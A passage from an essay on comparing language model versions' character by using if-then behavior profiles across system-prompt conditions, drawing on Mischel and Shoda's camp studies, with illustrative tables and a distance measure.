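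The researchers then split the observations into two samples and correlated each child's two profiles. If the variation were only noise, the average correlation would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. All four were statistically significant, but the last two were low, so the profiles describe some behaviors much better than others.

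For a language model, the "if" can be a system prompt, a visible tool or a user's plea for reassurance, and the "then" is the score on the probe. Two versions share a character to the extent that their profiles match. In the invented profiles below, each score is the percentage of replies to the story probe that point out the slip.

| Condition | Old version | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|---|
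| No system prompt | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| Prompt asking for warmth | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Prompt asking for accuracy | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Unneeded tool | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Average | 65 | 75 | 65 |

Version A is 10 points franker everywhere, and its profile has exactly the same shape as the old version's (correlation 1). Version B has the same average as the old version but almost the opposite shape (correlation −0.8). An average would miss the change in B, and a correlation would miss the change in A. A measure of distance includes both:

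D² = Σ w(i) × d(i)² = (average difference)² + variance of the differences

Here d(i) is the new score minus the old one in condition i, and w(i) is that condition's weight. The weights add up to 1, and both the average and the variance use them. With equal weights, D is 10 points for A, all from the average, and about 21 points for B, all from the variance. The variance is the interaction between version and condition, which this approach treats as part of character instead of as a complication.

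Raw profiles can look alike just because a condition affects all models in the same way. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of coldness, the validation failures of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 correlate at about 0.67 across four prompts. Subtracting the average of the four tested models under each prompt, a simple form of what Mischel and Shoda did for children, changes the correlation to about −0.76. Relative to the other models, Grok did worst under the friendly baseline prompt, the only one where Gemini did better than average. Four models and four prompts are too few for a firm result, and subtracting an average that includes both models lowers the correlation. But the change of sign shows that a match between raw profiles can be misleading.

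Testers also need to know how well a version matches itself, which they can check by measuring each profile twice with different stories, as the camp researchers did with separate samples of behavior. If the old version's two profiles correlate at 0.9 with each other but only 0.5 with the new version's, the pattern has probably changed. But a correlation of 0.5 between versions is little evidence of a change if the old version's own profiles also correlate at only 0.5.

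### Choosing and weighting the conditions

The main weakness of profiles is that someone has to choose the conditions. With equal weights, a tester who adds three more wordings of the warm prompt gives warmth four times the influence. Weighting conditions by how often users meet them makes the result depend on users' habits, which can change. In the invented table from the first section, the new model's average lead is 20w − 10 points, where w is the weight of the old interface, so the lead is positive when w is above one half and negative when it is below. The distance D is 10 points whatever the weight, so the tester can say firmly that the models differ but not which of them is franker overall.

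The philosophy of dispositions has the same difficulty. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. This allows degrees of fragility, and an object wrapped in packing can still count as fragile because a few unusual cases barely change the proportion. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is no obvious way to count or weight infinitely many possible cases.

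Mischel and Shoda warn that profiles will be unstable if the situations matter to the researcher but not to the people under study. In the camp study, researchers asked children and staff to describe other children and looked for the circumstances they mentioned. The two features that stood out were whether an encounter was positive or negative and whether it involved an adult or another child. Describing situations by such features, rather than by places such as the dining hall or playground, lets researchers apply the results elsewhere.

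Testers could treat interfaces the same way. "The October prompt", like "the dining hall", may be gone by the next release, but testers can reproduce a feature such as "a prompt that forbids softening criticism" in several wordings and reuse it. Experiments can show which features matter. Huang and colleagues, for instance, found that a plea for reassurance changed models' answers much more than signs of distress did. As with hard test items, the tester should choose these features using other models.

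*Where is the Mind?* suggests another way to limit the choice, by defining a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that researchers can recognize again. On what it calls the model-persona view, everything a model does while one persona is active belongs to the same mind. A tester comparing two assistants could then leave out conversations in which either model drifted into a different persona. This depends on personas having reasonably clear boundaries inside the model, and the evidence for that is still partial. Leaving out those conversations could also hide an important change, because the scores would not show that a new version drifts more easily.

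### A difference that appears in only one interface

Suppose two versions each point out the changed name in 70% of replies, whether they are given no system prompt, a neutral prompt or an unneeded tool. Under a new product prompt, the old version still does so in 70% of replies, but the new one does so in 50%.

Both versions received the same prompt and only the new one became less frank, so their weights must differ in how they respond to it. A tester who locates character in the weights and trusts the bare condition would still report no change of character and say that the prompt masks the new version's frankness. The tester can accept the difference and still locate character in the weights by counting sensitivity to prompts as one of the model's dispositions. But then the bare condition has no special status, and the tester has to describe the weights by a profile of the model's behavior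 across conditions.

If character belongs to the product, whether it has changed depends on what each product contains. Users who move from the old version to the new one under this prompt get a less frank assistant, even though the two versions score the same elsewhere. If the company never releases the prompt, there is no change to report.

Comparing profiles shows that the new version becomes less frank when it receives this prompt. If the four conditions have equal weight, a 20-point difference in one of them gives a D of 10 points, the square root of the average squared difference of 100. If the product prompt accounts for 90% of use, D rises to about 19. The tester should then try other prompts with the same features. If the drop occurs with all of them, it is a general difference in how the versions respond. If it disappears when the tester rewords one sentence, the versions may differ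 only in how they respond to that sentence.

Some differences appear only without a system prompt, as most of the mental-health regressions in Opus 4.8 did. Someone who thinks character belongs to the weights would call this a real decline that the claude.ai prompt masks. Someone who judges the product would report a smaller decline on claude.ai than in an outside app without similar instructions. A profile records results with and without the system prompt, so an outside developer can use it to see which instructions the app needs.
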